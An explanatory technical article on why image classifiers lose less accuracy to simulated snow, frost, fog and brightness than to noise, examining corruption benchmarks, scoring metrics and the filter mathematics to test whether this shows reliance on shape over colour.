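# Why image classifiers withstand snow, frost and fog, and how to test whether they rely on shape or colour

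## Weather corruptions and the cues a classifier can use

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on labelled pictures until the outputs mostly match the labels. A classifier that does well on clean photographs can do much worse on degraded ones, so researchers also test it on photographs with simulated noise, blur or bad weather.

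Many models lose less accuracy to simulated snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight brightness (together, the weather corruptions) than to noise. A common explanation is that weather washes out colour but leaves spatial structure (the arrangement of edges and parts in an image) visible, and that these models recognise objects by spatial structure, not colour. Does a modest loss under weather corruptions show that a model works this way?

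### The models

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky describes a widely used collection that stores each picture as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel in a 32-by-32 square. The same numbers encode both shape and colour. The outline of a fox is where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and its colour is the balance of red, green and blue at each pixel. A change such as fog alters these numbers, so it can affect shape and colour at once.

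A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across this grid. In the early layers, each filter responds to a pattern in a tiny region, such as an edge at a certain angle. Deeper layers combine these responses over larger areas, and the last layer gives a probability for every class (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*). AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made this design dominant, and the later, more accurate ResNet-50 are both CNNs.

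A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels a side, and processes them much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Any patch can influence how the model processes any other, from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, point out that every layer of a CNN is built to use the relations between neighbouring pixels, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training pictures. Their ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on 14 to 300 million.

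CLIP differs in that it learned to match 400 million online pictures with the text that accompanied them, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each candidate label and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on those particular classes. The part that processes the picture can be a CNN or a ViT.

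A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that handles pictures and text together. CLIP is one, but people now mostly use the term for systems that take a picture and a question and write an answer.

### The test images

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is only 32 pixels a side, so it shows little fine detail such as fur or feathers. ImageNet is far larger. In this field, the name usually means the 1,000-class subset from a yearly competition, which has about 1.3 million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the photographs came from Flickr and other search engines and that each has one correct label,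 even if it shows several things.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the corrupted versions, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. They wrote 15 algorithms, each imitating one way in which a picture can go wrong, and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
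| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which makes 75 altered versions of every test image. The algorithms include some randomness where possible, so that no two images get the same fog cloud. According to the data record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the CIFAR-10-C file for each corruption starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same 10,000 at severity 5.

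Papers don't all group weather corruptions the same way. *Larger is not Better*, a survey by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), lists brightness under "digital", so an average for "weather" may cover three corruptions in one paper and four in another. This difference matters because brightness is usually the mildest of the four.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made four spare corruptions, one per group, for checking a model during development. CIFAR-10-C includes them, which is why some papers count 19. One of the spares, "saturate", changes how colourful a picture is, but none of the 15 main corruptions changes colourfulness alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the main corruptions to imitate faults that cameras and weather produce, not to test which cue a model uses.

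Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, and they ask anyone who does it to say so. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one kind of blur did not necessarily perform well on another, so a good score after such training could mean only that the network handles the corruption it was trained on. The two researchers allow ordinary training techniques such as cropping and mirroring, as well as distortions that are not in the benchmark.

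### Three ways to score the loss

Write E for a model's error rate, the percentage of images it labels wrongly. The standard score for a corruption c is the corruption error (CE), which adds up the model's error over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Each model's error is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 86.7% under snow but only 56.5% under brightness, according to an appendix of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. A low corruption error for fog therefore means that a model has improved a lot on AlexNet under fog, but fog may still be hard for it.

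Corruption error also rewards a model for being accurate in the first place. Relative corruption error tries to take that out by subtracting the error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Retained accuracy needs no AlexNet at all:

$$\text{Retained accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on the original images}}$$

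Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, call this ratio "relative accuracy". Guessing keeps it above zero, since a guess is right for one CIFAR-10 image in ten. A model with 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images would still have a relative accuracy of about 11% if the corruption destroyed all the information in the images. When Burgert and colleagues compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescale so that guessing counts as zero.

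Suppose two models are tested in fog, with accuracy averaged over the five severities. Suppose also that AlexNet's error is 40% on clean images and 80% in fog.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | A |
| Accuracy in fog | 70% | 45% | A |
| Corruption error | 30/80 = 37.5% | 55/80 = 68.8% | A |
| Relative corruption error | 20/40 = 50% | 15/40 = 37.5% | B |
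| Retained accuracy | 70/90 = 77.8% | 45/60 = 75% | A |

Model A makes fewer mistakes than model B in fog, so it does better on corruption error. B does better on relative corruption error, because its accuracy drops 15 points in fog while A's drops 20. A retains a larger share of its clean accuracy, because B's 15-point drop is a quarter of the 60% it started with. If B had scored 50% in fog instead of 45%, it would have retained 83.3% of its clean accuracy and done better than A on that measure too.

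Real models show the same split. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's corruption error is 76.7%, clearly better than AlexNet's 100%, but its relative corruption error is 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. The two measures that start from a model's own clean accuracy are more useful for studying cues, because they measure how much accuracy the model loses when the picture changes.

### The cues in a picture of a fox

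A photograph of a red fox in a field contains several cues that a classifier can use. Global shape is the outline of the whole animal and the layout of its large parts, with a long body on thin legs, a bushy tail at one end and a pointed head at the other. Local shape is the edges and contours of small parts, such as the triangle of an ear or the taper of the muzzle. Global and local shape together make up spatial structure. Texture is fine, repeated surface detail, such as the fur. Colour is the rusty hue and its saturation (how strong the hue is), but not how light or dark the fox is. A greyscale copy loses the colour and keeps the rest, including the contrast between the dark legs and the pale grass.

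The boundaries between these cues are somewhat blurry. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes texture as a cue that stays recognisable when you cut the image into small patches of various sizes. Fox fur meets this criterion because a small patch still looks like fur, whereas half an ear is hard to recognise as an ear. Repeated objects can also count as texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) treats a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape.

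Global and local shape are also separate cues. Baker and colleagues took six black silhouettes, including a camel and a violin, that a CNN called VGG-19 could recognise, and altered them in two ways. Rearranging the parts destroyed the global shape but kept most of the small contours. VGG-19 still had the right label among its top five guesses for five of the six, while people who saw the pictures for one second named only 23% correctly. Giving the outline a sawtooth edge kept the global shape but destroyed the small contours. People then named 92% correctly, while VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for none of them. So "the model uses shape" can mean that it uses the global shape or that it uses the small contours. Six silhouettes are enough to show this difference, but not to settle how CNNs in general behave.

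In ordinary photographs, the cues occur together. A red fox has a fox's outline, fur and a rusty coat, so a model could identify it correctly using any of them. Baker and colleagues add that a model may have learned shape information that stays hidden because another cue determines its answer.

### Reliance and preference

There are two ways to separate the cues, and they measure different things. The first, a cue-conflict test, uses images in which two cues point to different classes. It measures preference, meaning which cue decides the classifier's answer. For example, Geirhos and colleagues gave a photograph of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified the image as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, while people still call it a cat.

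The other way is to weaken one cue and count how many correct answers become wrong. This suppression test measures reliance, or how much correct classification of ordinary images depends on the cue. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliance from the quantity the first method measures and warn that neither can substitute for the other.

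A model can prefer colour without relying on it much. Suppose someone recolours a red fox white and the model answers "Arctic fox". The model followed colour when the cues conflicted, so it prefers colour in that picture. But if the same model labels nearly all greyscale photographs of red foxes correctly, its reliance on colour is low. Burgert and colleagues suggest that, when cues conflict, a model may follow one because it is conspicuous in the image, even if the model seldom needs it.

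Preference scores also don't show how well a model uses either cue. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One identifies the shape correctly in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2%, while the other scores 80% and 20%. Both have the same four-to-one preference for shape, though the first can hardly use either cue. Reliance scores are hard to interpret because the accuracy lost depends on both the model and how much useful information the alteration removed. Jiang and colleagues stress that a heavy blur and a light greyscale filter don't remove the same amount.

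### From weather to shape

One argument that classifiers rely on shape treats bad weather as an unplanned test of what happens when colour is suppressed. Fog pales a red fox, and snow and frost lay white or grey over it, but a viewer can still make out the body, tail and ears. A classifier that depended on the rusty coat should often fail on these images. The classifier still mostly answers "red fox", so, on this argument, it must rely little on colour and use a cue that remains visible, most obviously spatial structure.

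Random noise breaks up small edges and hides fine detail, but the average hue of a large patch of fox fur stays roughly the same. A model that depended on colour should therefore do fairly well under noise and badly in fog. Many models do better in fog than under noise, as we would expect if they relied more on edges and parts than on hue.

The inference also fits an influential claim that relying on shape makes classifiers more robust. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. In cue-conflict tests, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching shape rose from 22% for the ordinary network to 81% for the retrained one. The retrained network also performed better under almost all the distortions they tried, except blur, and they attributed this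 robustness to its reliance on shape. On that view, a model that withstands snow is benefiting from having learned shape.

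## How much accuracy snow, frost, fog and brightness cost

The argument that robustness to weather shows reliance on shape assumes that classifiers lose little accuracy in bad weather. Losing little accuracy could mean that a model still labels most images correctly, or only that it is more accurate in bad weather than on noisy images. Some models meet only one of these standards.

### Small pictures

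The assumption does best on CIFAR-10-C. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer variant of ResNet with much wider layers, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These are its accuracies in simulated fog:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |

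The network's accuracy in fog falls by only about five points between severity 1 and severity 4, but by another 16 at severity 5. Its average over the five severities is 90%, which is fairly close to its accuracy in light and medium fog but well above its accuracy in the densest fog.

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a trained model to the images it receives in use. Papers on it usually list the unadjusted model's errors as a baseline, so they are a good source of figures for the other weather types. The errors below, from *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), are for a standard WideResNet-28-10 at severity 5. The last column shows the same network's errors after one of the simplest adjustments.

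| Corruption | Error | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 72.9% | 36.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 72.3% | 28.1% |
| Shot noise | 65.7% | 26.1% |
| Frost | 41.3% | 17.4% |
| Fog | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Snow | 25.1% | 17.3% |
| Brightness | 9.3% | 8.4% |

Before adjustment, the average error is 25.4% for the four weather corruptions and 70.3% for the three kinds of noise. The network still labels about three-quarters of the images correctly in the heaviest snow and fog. Frost is worse, with two in five images labelled incorrectly. Leaving brightness out of the weather group, as some papers do, raises the average weather error to 30.8%.

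Many papers report results only at severity 5, but Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a standard WideResNet-28-10 at all five severities in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. The model was at least 90% accurate under brightness changes up to severity 3 and fog at severity 1, where they see essentially no shift for an adaptation method to correct. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, accuracy fell from 86.9% at severity 1 to 56.5% at severity 5.

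The adjustment in the last column of the table cuts the average noise error from 70.3% to 30.2% and the average weather error from 25.4% to 14.6%, shrinking the gap between them from 45 points to 16. Many layers in this network rescale their signals using an average and a spread recorded during training. The adjustment replaces these two numbers with the average and spread of the current batch of test images, without using labels or changing the learned filters. Most of the original gap therefore arose because noise upsets the rescaling more than weather does, so the gap is weak evidence about whether the network learned to use edges or hues.

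Other networks lose different amounts of accuracy on the same images. *Singular Value Penalization and Semantic Data Augmentation for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that WideResNet-40-2, a deeper but narrower network, has errors of 14.2% in snow, 15.3% in frost, 17.5% in fog and 7.6% under brightness, all at severity 5. Its frost error is little more than a third of the wider network's, and its noise errors are also far lower, between 23% and 29%.

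Training alone can greatly change how much accuracy a network loses in fog. Yin and colleagues trained another WideResNet-28-10 on images with added random noise, matched to fog in its mix of coarse and fine patterns, to see whether this would help in fog. Instead, accuracy in fog at severity 5 fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

CIFAR-100-C applies the same corruptions to pictures from 100 classes. At severity 5, the ResNeXt-29 network has an error rate of 39.5% in snow, 45.8% in frost, 50.3% in fog and 29.5% under brightness. The rate is higher under Gaussian noise (73.0%) and shot noise (68.0%), but under impulse noise it is only 39.4%, which is lower than in fog.

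### Larger photographs

On ImageNet-C, the loss is hard to call small. Hendrycks and Dietterich list corruption errors for ResNet-50 of 78% in snow, 75% in frost, 66% in fog and 57% under brightness. Multiplied by AlexNet's average error in snow, the first figure becomes a plain error rate of

$$0.78 \times 86.7\% \approx 68\%$$

for ResNet-50. On clean images its error is 23.9%. Snow therefore cuts its accuracy from 76% to 32%, averaged over the five severities, and the model retains only about 43% of its clean accuracy. Brightness is much milder. The same calculation gives an error of 32%, so ResNet-50 retains 89%.

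At severity 5 the losses are larger still. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) lists errors for a ResNet-50 and for a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-base, neither of them adjusted to the test images:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 error | ViT-base error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 97.8% | 53.0% |
| Shot noise | 97.1% | 51.8% |
| Impulse noise | 98.2% | 52.1% |
| Snow | 83.5% | 49.9% |
| Frost | 77.1% | 54.2% |
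| Fog | 75.9% | 57.7% |
| Brightness | 41.3% | 26.4% |

ResNet-50 is more accurate in all four kinds of weather than under any noise, but noise harms this model so much that almost any other corruption looks mild by comparison. In snow, it labels only about one image in six correctly.

The ViT makes fewer errors than ResNet-50 everywhere, but it does only slightly better in weather than under noise. Frost and fog cause it more errors than any of the three kinds of noise, snow causes slightly fewer, and only brightness is clearly easier. The order of snow, frost and fog also reverses, with snow the worst for ResNet-50 and fog the worst for the ViT. If doing better in fog than under noise is a sign that a model relies on edges and parts, only ResNet-50 shows it.

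One likely reason the loss is so much larger on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C is that ImageNet has more classes. A pale, blurry ship is still easy to tell from a frog, but ImageNet has several kinds of fox, and a model may confuse them when the details are lost. The CIFAR-100-C figures fit this explanation, although they come from a different network. Severity 5 may also remove a different share of the useful information from a 32-pixel picture than from a large photograph. We can't separate these causes with the figures above, because the networks differ as well as the images.

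### Newer models

Many recent systems build on a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. Examples include CLIP's image encoder and Google's SigLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, and Meta's DINO models, which learn from pictures alone.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares such encoders by freezing each one and training only a simple final layer to recognise the ImageNet classes. DINOv3 was the most robust of them on ImageNet-C, ahead of SigLIP 2. The ranking uses a single score for all 15 corruptions, so an encoder could come first by handling noise and blur very well and still have trouble with snow, frost or fog.

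Even changes in brightness can hurt a model that learned from pictures and text. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests three such models, CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, without further training. ALIGN was the most accurate of the three at recognising people in clean images. Changes in brightness and contrast barely affected CLIP, but beyond a moderate level they made ALIGN much less accurate.

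Snow and fog do serious damage to at least one recent vision-language system. NaVid is an agent that follows written instructions to move through a building, using what its camera shows. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *FlowDec*, ran it in simulated scenes with 12 corruptions and counted how often it stopped within three metres of the goal. They used two sets of routes, R2R-CE and RxR-CE:

| Camera images | Success on R2R-CE | Success on RxR-CE |
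|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4% | 45.7% |
| Brightness | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| Snow | 21.3% | 30.4% |
| Fog | 17.3% | 29.2% |

Fog reduced accuracy the most of the 12 corruptions on both sets, and snow reduced it about as much as Gaussian noise did. Zhang and Chen think the cause is the training data, which include plenty of lighting changes and motion blur but hardly any weather. If they are right, a model stays accurate under conditions that were in its training data, whichever cue it uses.

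NaVid's success on the navigation benchmark R2R-CE falls by more than half in fog, but that doesn't mean the model misidentifies half of what it sees. An episode takes about 70 steps, and a few wrong turns can be enough to miss the goal.

### More realistic weather

The figures so far come from software that adds simulated weather to clean images. Real weather might be easier or harder for classifiers, and some results from satellite images seem to suggest that it is easier.

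*Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) studies segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, here as ground, foliage, building, water or road. The images have red, green and blue bands, and some of the models also use a near-infrared band, which the eye can't see. The paper scores the models by mean intersection over union, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

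Bishoff and colleagues' models did better on "physically realistic" snow and fog than on the standard ImageNet-C versions. But the realistic versions differ only in the near-infrared band. Fresh snow reflects nearly all visible light but only about 60% of near-infrared light, so they made the added snow 40% dimmer in that band. They also weakened the fog there, because near-infrared light passes through haze more easily.

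For a model that uses only colour images, the realistic filters are no milder than the standard ones. Such a model scored 0.761 on clean images, 0.46 in snow and 0.47 in fog, averaged over the five severities. Its score for foliage fell from 0.75 to 0.27 in snow. A model that took in all four bands together scored 0.65 in snow and 0.61 in fog, but the weather affected its extra band, infrared, less. These results show the value of infrared data in bad weather and aren't evidence that the standard filters exaggerate the effect of snow on an ordinary photograph.

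In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, on photographs of real bad weather. They trained the detector, called Faster R-CNN, on clear-weather driving photographs from the BDD100k collection and tested it on photographs from the same collection labelled "rainy" or "snowy". Its average precision, a score out of 100 for how well it finds objects without raising false alarms, was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow, so it kept 99% of its clear-weather score in rain and 85% in snow.

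Michaelis and colleagues warn, however, that the weather in these photographs is often mild. Many of the "rainy" ones show only a wet road. The clear and snowy photographs also show different streets and cars, whereas a benchmark like ImageNet-C compares each image with an altered copy of itself. The 15% loss in snow could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the snow itself, depending on whether the snowy scenes were otherwise harder or easier.

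The same researchers also tested the detector on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with carefully rendered fog. The images are still simulated, but the fog depends on distance. Light from an object d metres away keeps a fraction

$$e^{-\beta d}$$

of its strength, where β sets the density of the fog. In the densest version, β is 0.02 per metre, so an object 50 metres away keeps 37%. The detector's score fell from 36.4 on clear images to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened, and at the densest level it kept only 51% of its clear-weather score.

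Michaelis and colleagues also trained detectors on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for classifiers. In the densest fog, the detector trained only on repainted photographs scored 22.5, against 18.7 for the ordinary detector. In real snow, a detector trained the same way kept a larger share of its clear-weather score than the ordinary one (89% against 85%), but it still scored lower (18.7 against 23.6) because it had been worse in clear weather.

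*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares segmentation models' scores on standard simulated corruptions at severity 3 with their scores on ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. Models with a higher average score under the simulated corruptions also tended strongly to score higher on ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation for the snow filter. The two papers use nearly the same words to describe what appears to be the same comparison, so they are best treated as one piece of evidence.

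Simulated corruptions are useful for choosing between models, but they can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose in real snow. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* therefore goes too far in concluding that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. A strong correlation between accuracy under simulated and real corruptions means that the simulations rank models in roughly the right order. The correlation would be just as strong if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in simulated snow. Models that score higher on clean images may also score higher under every condition, which would produce a correlation even if the simulations imitated weather poorly.

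### When the loss is modest

The table below shows the main results as the share of its clean score that each model loses. The scores measure different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. The sign ≤ marks an upper limit, calculated as if the model made no errors on clean images. A dash means the comparison has no figure for that weather type.

| Images | Model | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
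|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | WideResNet-28-10 | ≤25% | ≤41% | ≤26% | ≤9% |
| ImageNet-C, average of severities | ResNet-50 | 57% | – | – | 11% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ResNet-50 | 78% | 70% | 68% | 23% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ViT-base | ≤50% | ≤54% | ≤58% | ≤26% |
| R2R-CE routes | NaVid | 49% | – | 58% | 17% |
| RxR-CE routes | NaVid | 33% | – | 36% | 11% |
| Satellite images, average of severities | Colour-only segmentation model | 40% | – | 38% | – |
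| BDD100k, real snow | Faster R-CNN | 15% | – | – | – |
| Foggy Cityscapes, densest fog | Faster R-CNN | – | – | 49% | – |

The accuracy loss under brightness is modest in most of these models, though not in ALIGN. It is also modest in light and medium fog on CIFAR-10-C, and perhaps in the mild real snow in BDD100k. The loss is more than modest for ResNet-50 in snow, even averaged over the severities, and in dense fog almost everywhere outside CIFAR-10-C. Weather reduces accuracy less than noise does for ResNet-50 and both WideResNets, but not for ViT-base or NaVid. An explanation of why classifiers withstand weather therefore has to cover models that withstand it rather badly, and some that handle noise just as well.

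## What the weather filters change in an image and what they leave

The argument that classifiers withstand snow, frost and fog because they rely on shape works only if these filters remove colour and leave spatial structure visible. The filters are short programs, so we can work out what they do to any pixel. They mostly make colours paler without changing the hue, and they damage edges too much for the argument to hold.

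### The four filters

The constants in this section come from YAMLE, a software library with a copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, adapted to handle more image sizes and produce motion blur differently. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1 in each of the red, green and blue channels.

The fog filter starts by drawing a random grey cloud. It sets values at widely spaced points, then fills in the points between them with the average of their neighbours plus a random amount. It halves the spacing and repeats this with smaller random amounts until every pixel has a value. The filter then multiplies the cloud by a strength c, adds it equally to all three channels, and scales the result back down to the original range. If m is the highest value anywhere in the picture, a pixel value x under a cloud value p becomes

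$$x' = \frac{m\,(x + c\,p)}{m + c}$$

In most photographs m is close to 1, and the formula is then just a weighted average of picture and cloud:

$$x' = \frac{1}{1+c}\,x + \frac{c}{1+c}\,p$$

With c = 1.5, the result is 40% picture and 60% cloud. The cloud also has more fine detail at higher severities, because each time the spacing halves, the random amounts shrink to a quarter at severity 1 but only to about a half at severity 5.

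The snow filter whitens the picture before adding flakes. It makes a grey copy, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds 0.5, which turns most of it nearly white or brighter than white. It then mixes some of this copy into the original. In very vivid areas, where a channel is already higher than the grey copy, the filter leaves that channel unchanged. To make the flakes, it draws a grid of random numbers, enlarges it, sets everything below a cut-off to zero and smears the rest at a random slant. It adds these streaks to the picture, adds them again upside down, and lowers any value above 1 to 1.

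The frost filter takes a random piece of a photograph of ice, multiplies the original image by one weight and the ice by another, and adds them. The weights add up to more than 1, so the result is usually brighter than the original. The filter lowers any pixel value above the maximum to the maximum.

The brightness filter converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where value is the highest of the three channels. It adds a fixed amount to the value, caps the result at 1, and converts the pixel back.

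These are the constants for ImageNet-sized pictures:

| Constant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog: strength c | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog: decay (higher is smoother) | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Snow: weight of the original | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Snow: mean of the random numbers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Snow: enlargement | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
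| Snow: cut-off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Snow: blur radius in pixels | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Snow: blur spread | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Frost: weight of the picture | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Frost: weight of the ice | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Brightness: amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The random numbers for snow have a standard deviation of 0.3 at every severity.

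At the same severity level, the filters are much weaker in CIFAR-10-C than in ImageNet-C. Fog strength runs from 0.2 at severity 1 to 1.5 at severity 5, so the densest fog in CIFAR-10-C is as strong as the lightest in ImageNet-C. In snow, the weight of the original image falls from 0.95 to 0.8, so the strongest whitening also matches the weakest in ImageNet-C. Brightness rises by at most 0.3, and the ice in frost has a weight of at most 0.45, against 0.75 for the original image. The weaker filters are another reason, besides the number of classes, why networks lose much less accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C.

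### One orange pixel

Take a pixel from the red fox's coat with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60° and green at 120°. For a colour like this one, where red is the highest channel and blue the lowest, hue and saturation are

$$H = 60^\circ \times \frac{G - B}{R - B}, \qquad S = \frac{R - B}{R}$$

The pixel's hue is therefore 60° × 0.2/0.6 = 20°, and its saturation is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

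Suppose a pixel of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) is in fog of strength 1.5, under a cloud value of 0.5, in a picture whose highest value is 1. The filter adds 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to each channel, giving (1.55, 1.15, 0.95), then divides by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, giving (0.62, 0.46, 0.38). Saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.24/0.62, or about 0.39, but hue stays at 60° × 0.08/0.24 = 20°.

Fog keeps every pixel's hue at every severity, apart from small errors from rounding and saving the image. The formula for hue uses only the differences between the colour channels. The fog filter adds the same amount to all three channels, which leaves those differences unchanged, and then scales them all down by the same factor, which cancels out in the formula. The scaling also keeps every pixel from exceeding the maximum value.

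In snow, the same pixel has a grey value of about 0.50, using the standard weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. The brightened copy is 1.5 × 0.497 + 0.5 = 1.245. At severity 1 the filter takes 80% of the original and 20% of the copy:

$$0.8 \times (0.8,\ 0.4,\ 0.2) + 0.2 \times 1.245 = (0.89,\ 0.57,\ 0.41)$$

The hue is again 20°, and the saturation is 0.54. At severity 5, the mixing step raises red to 1. A flake that adds another 0.15 can then raise green and blue but not red, so the hue moves towards yellow. A thicker flake raises all three channels to 1, which produces white.

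The table uses the ImageNet constants to show how the filters change the pixel. The two ice values, one grey and one slightly blue, are made up for illustration.

| Filter | Red, green, blue | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 | 20° | 0.75 |
| Fog, severity 1, cloud 0.5 | 0.62, 0.46, 0.38 | 20° | 0.39 |
| Fog, severity 5, cloud 0.5 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.43 | 20° | 0.26 |
| Snow, severity 1, no flake | 0.89, 0.57, 0.41 | 20° | 0.54 |
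| Snow, severity 5, no flake | 1.00, 0.78, 0.67 | 20° | 0.33 |
| Snow, severity 5, flake of 0.15 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.82 | 37° | 0.18 |
| Frost, severity 5, grey ice (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.86, 0.62, 0.50 | 20° | 0.42 |
| Frost, severity 5, bluish ice (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.78, 0.62, 0.57 | 13° | 0.27 |
| Brightness, severity 5 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | 20° | 0.75 |

The brightness filter multiplies the three colour channels by the same factor, so hue and saturation stay the same and a dark brown patch becomes vivid orange. Good accuracy under this filter is therefore no evidence that a model can do without colour.

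Fog and snow weaken colour without removing it, so a model that withstands them may still rely on colour. In fog, a red fox's coat becomes a paler orange and a grey wolf's coat stays grey. A model that separated the two by hue would still have a signal to use, though it might fail because that signal is weaker.

Unlike the weather filters, Gaussian noise changes each colour channel by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5 on ImageNet-sized pictures. In the fox pixel, green exceeds blue by 0.2. At severity 5 the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.54 before clipping, so a single pixel's hue is almost no guide to the original colour. Averaging over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.05 and recover the orange.

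A colour-reliant model should therefore do well under noise and badly in fog only if it averages colour over large areas and needs the colour to be strong. A model that uses hue from small areas should do better in fog than under noise, a pattern people take as a sign of reliance on shape.

### What happens to edges

Fog weakens edges by shrinking the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the fox's dark leg has a value of 0.2 and the pale grass behind it 0.8. If the fog is about equally thick over both, severity 1 cuts the difference from 0.6 to 0.24, and severity 5 cuts it to 0.15. The edge stays in the same place, but an edge filter in the first layer of a CNN responds in proportion to the difference, so its response is weaker. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (2020) reports that convolutional filters respond weakly to images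 with this kind of corruption.

Snow is unusual because its mixing step increases differences in brightness. The step blends the image with a grey copy that has 1.5 times the original's contrast. This raises contrast by 10% at severity 1 and by 22.5% at severity 5, while differences between colours shrink to 80% and 55% of their original size. Without its later steps, snow would fit the description of a filter that removes colour and keeps structure.

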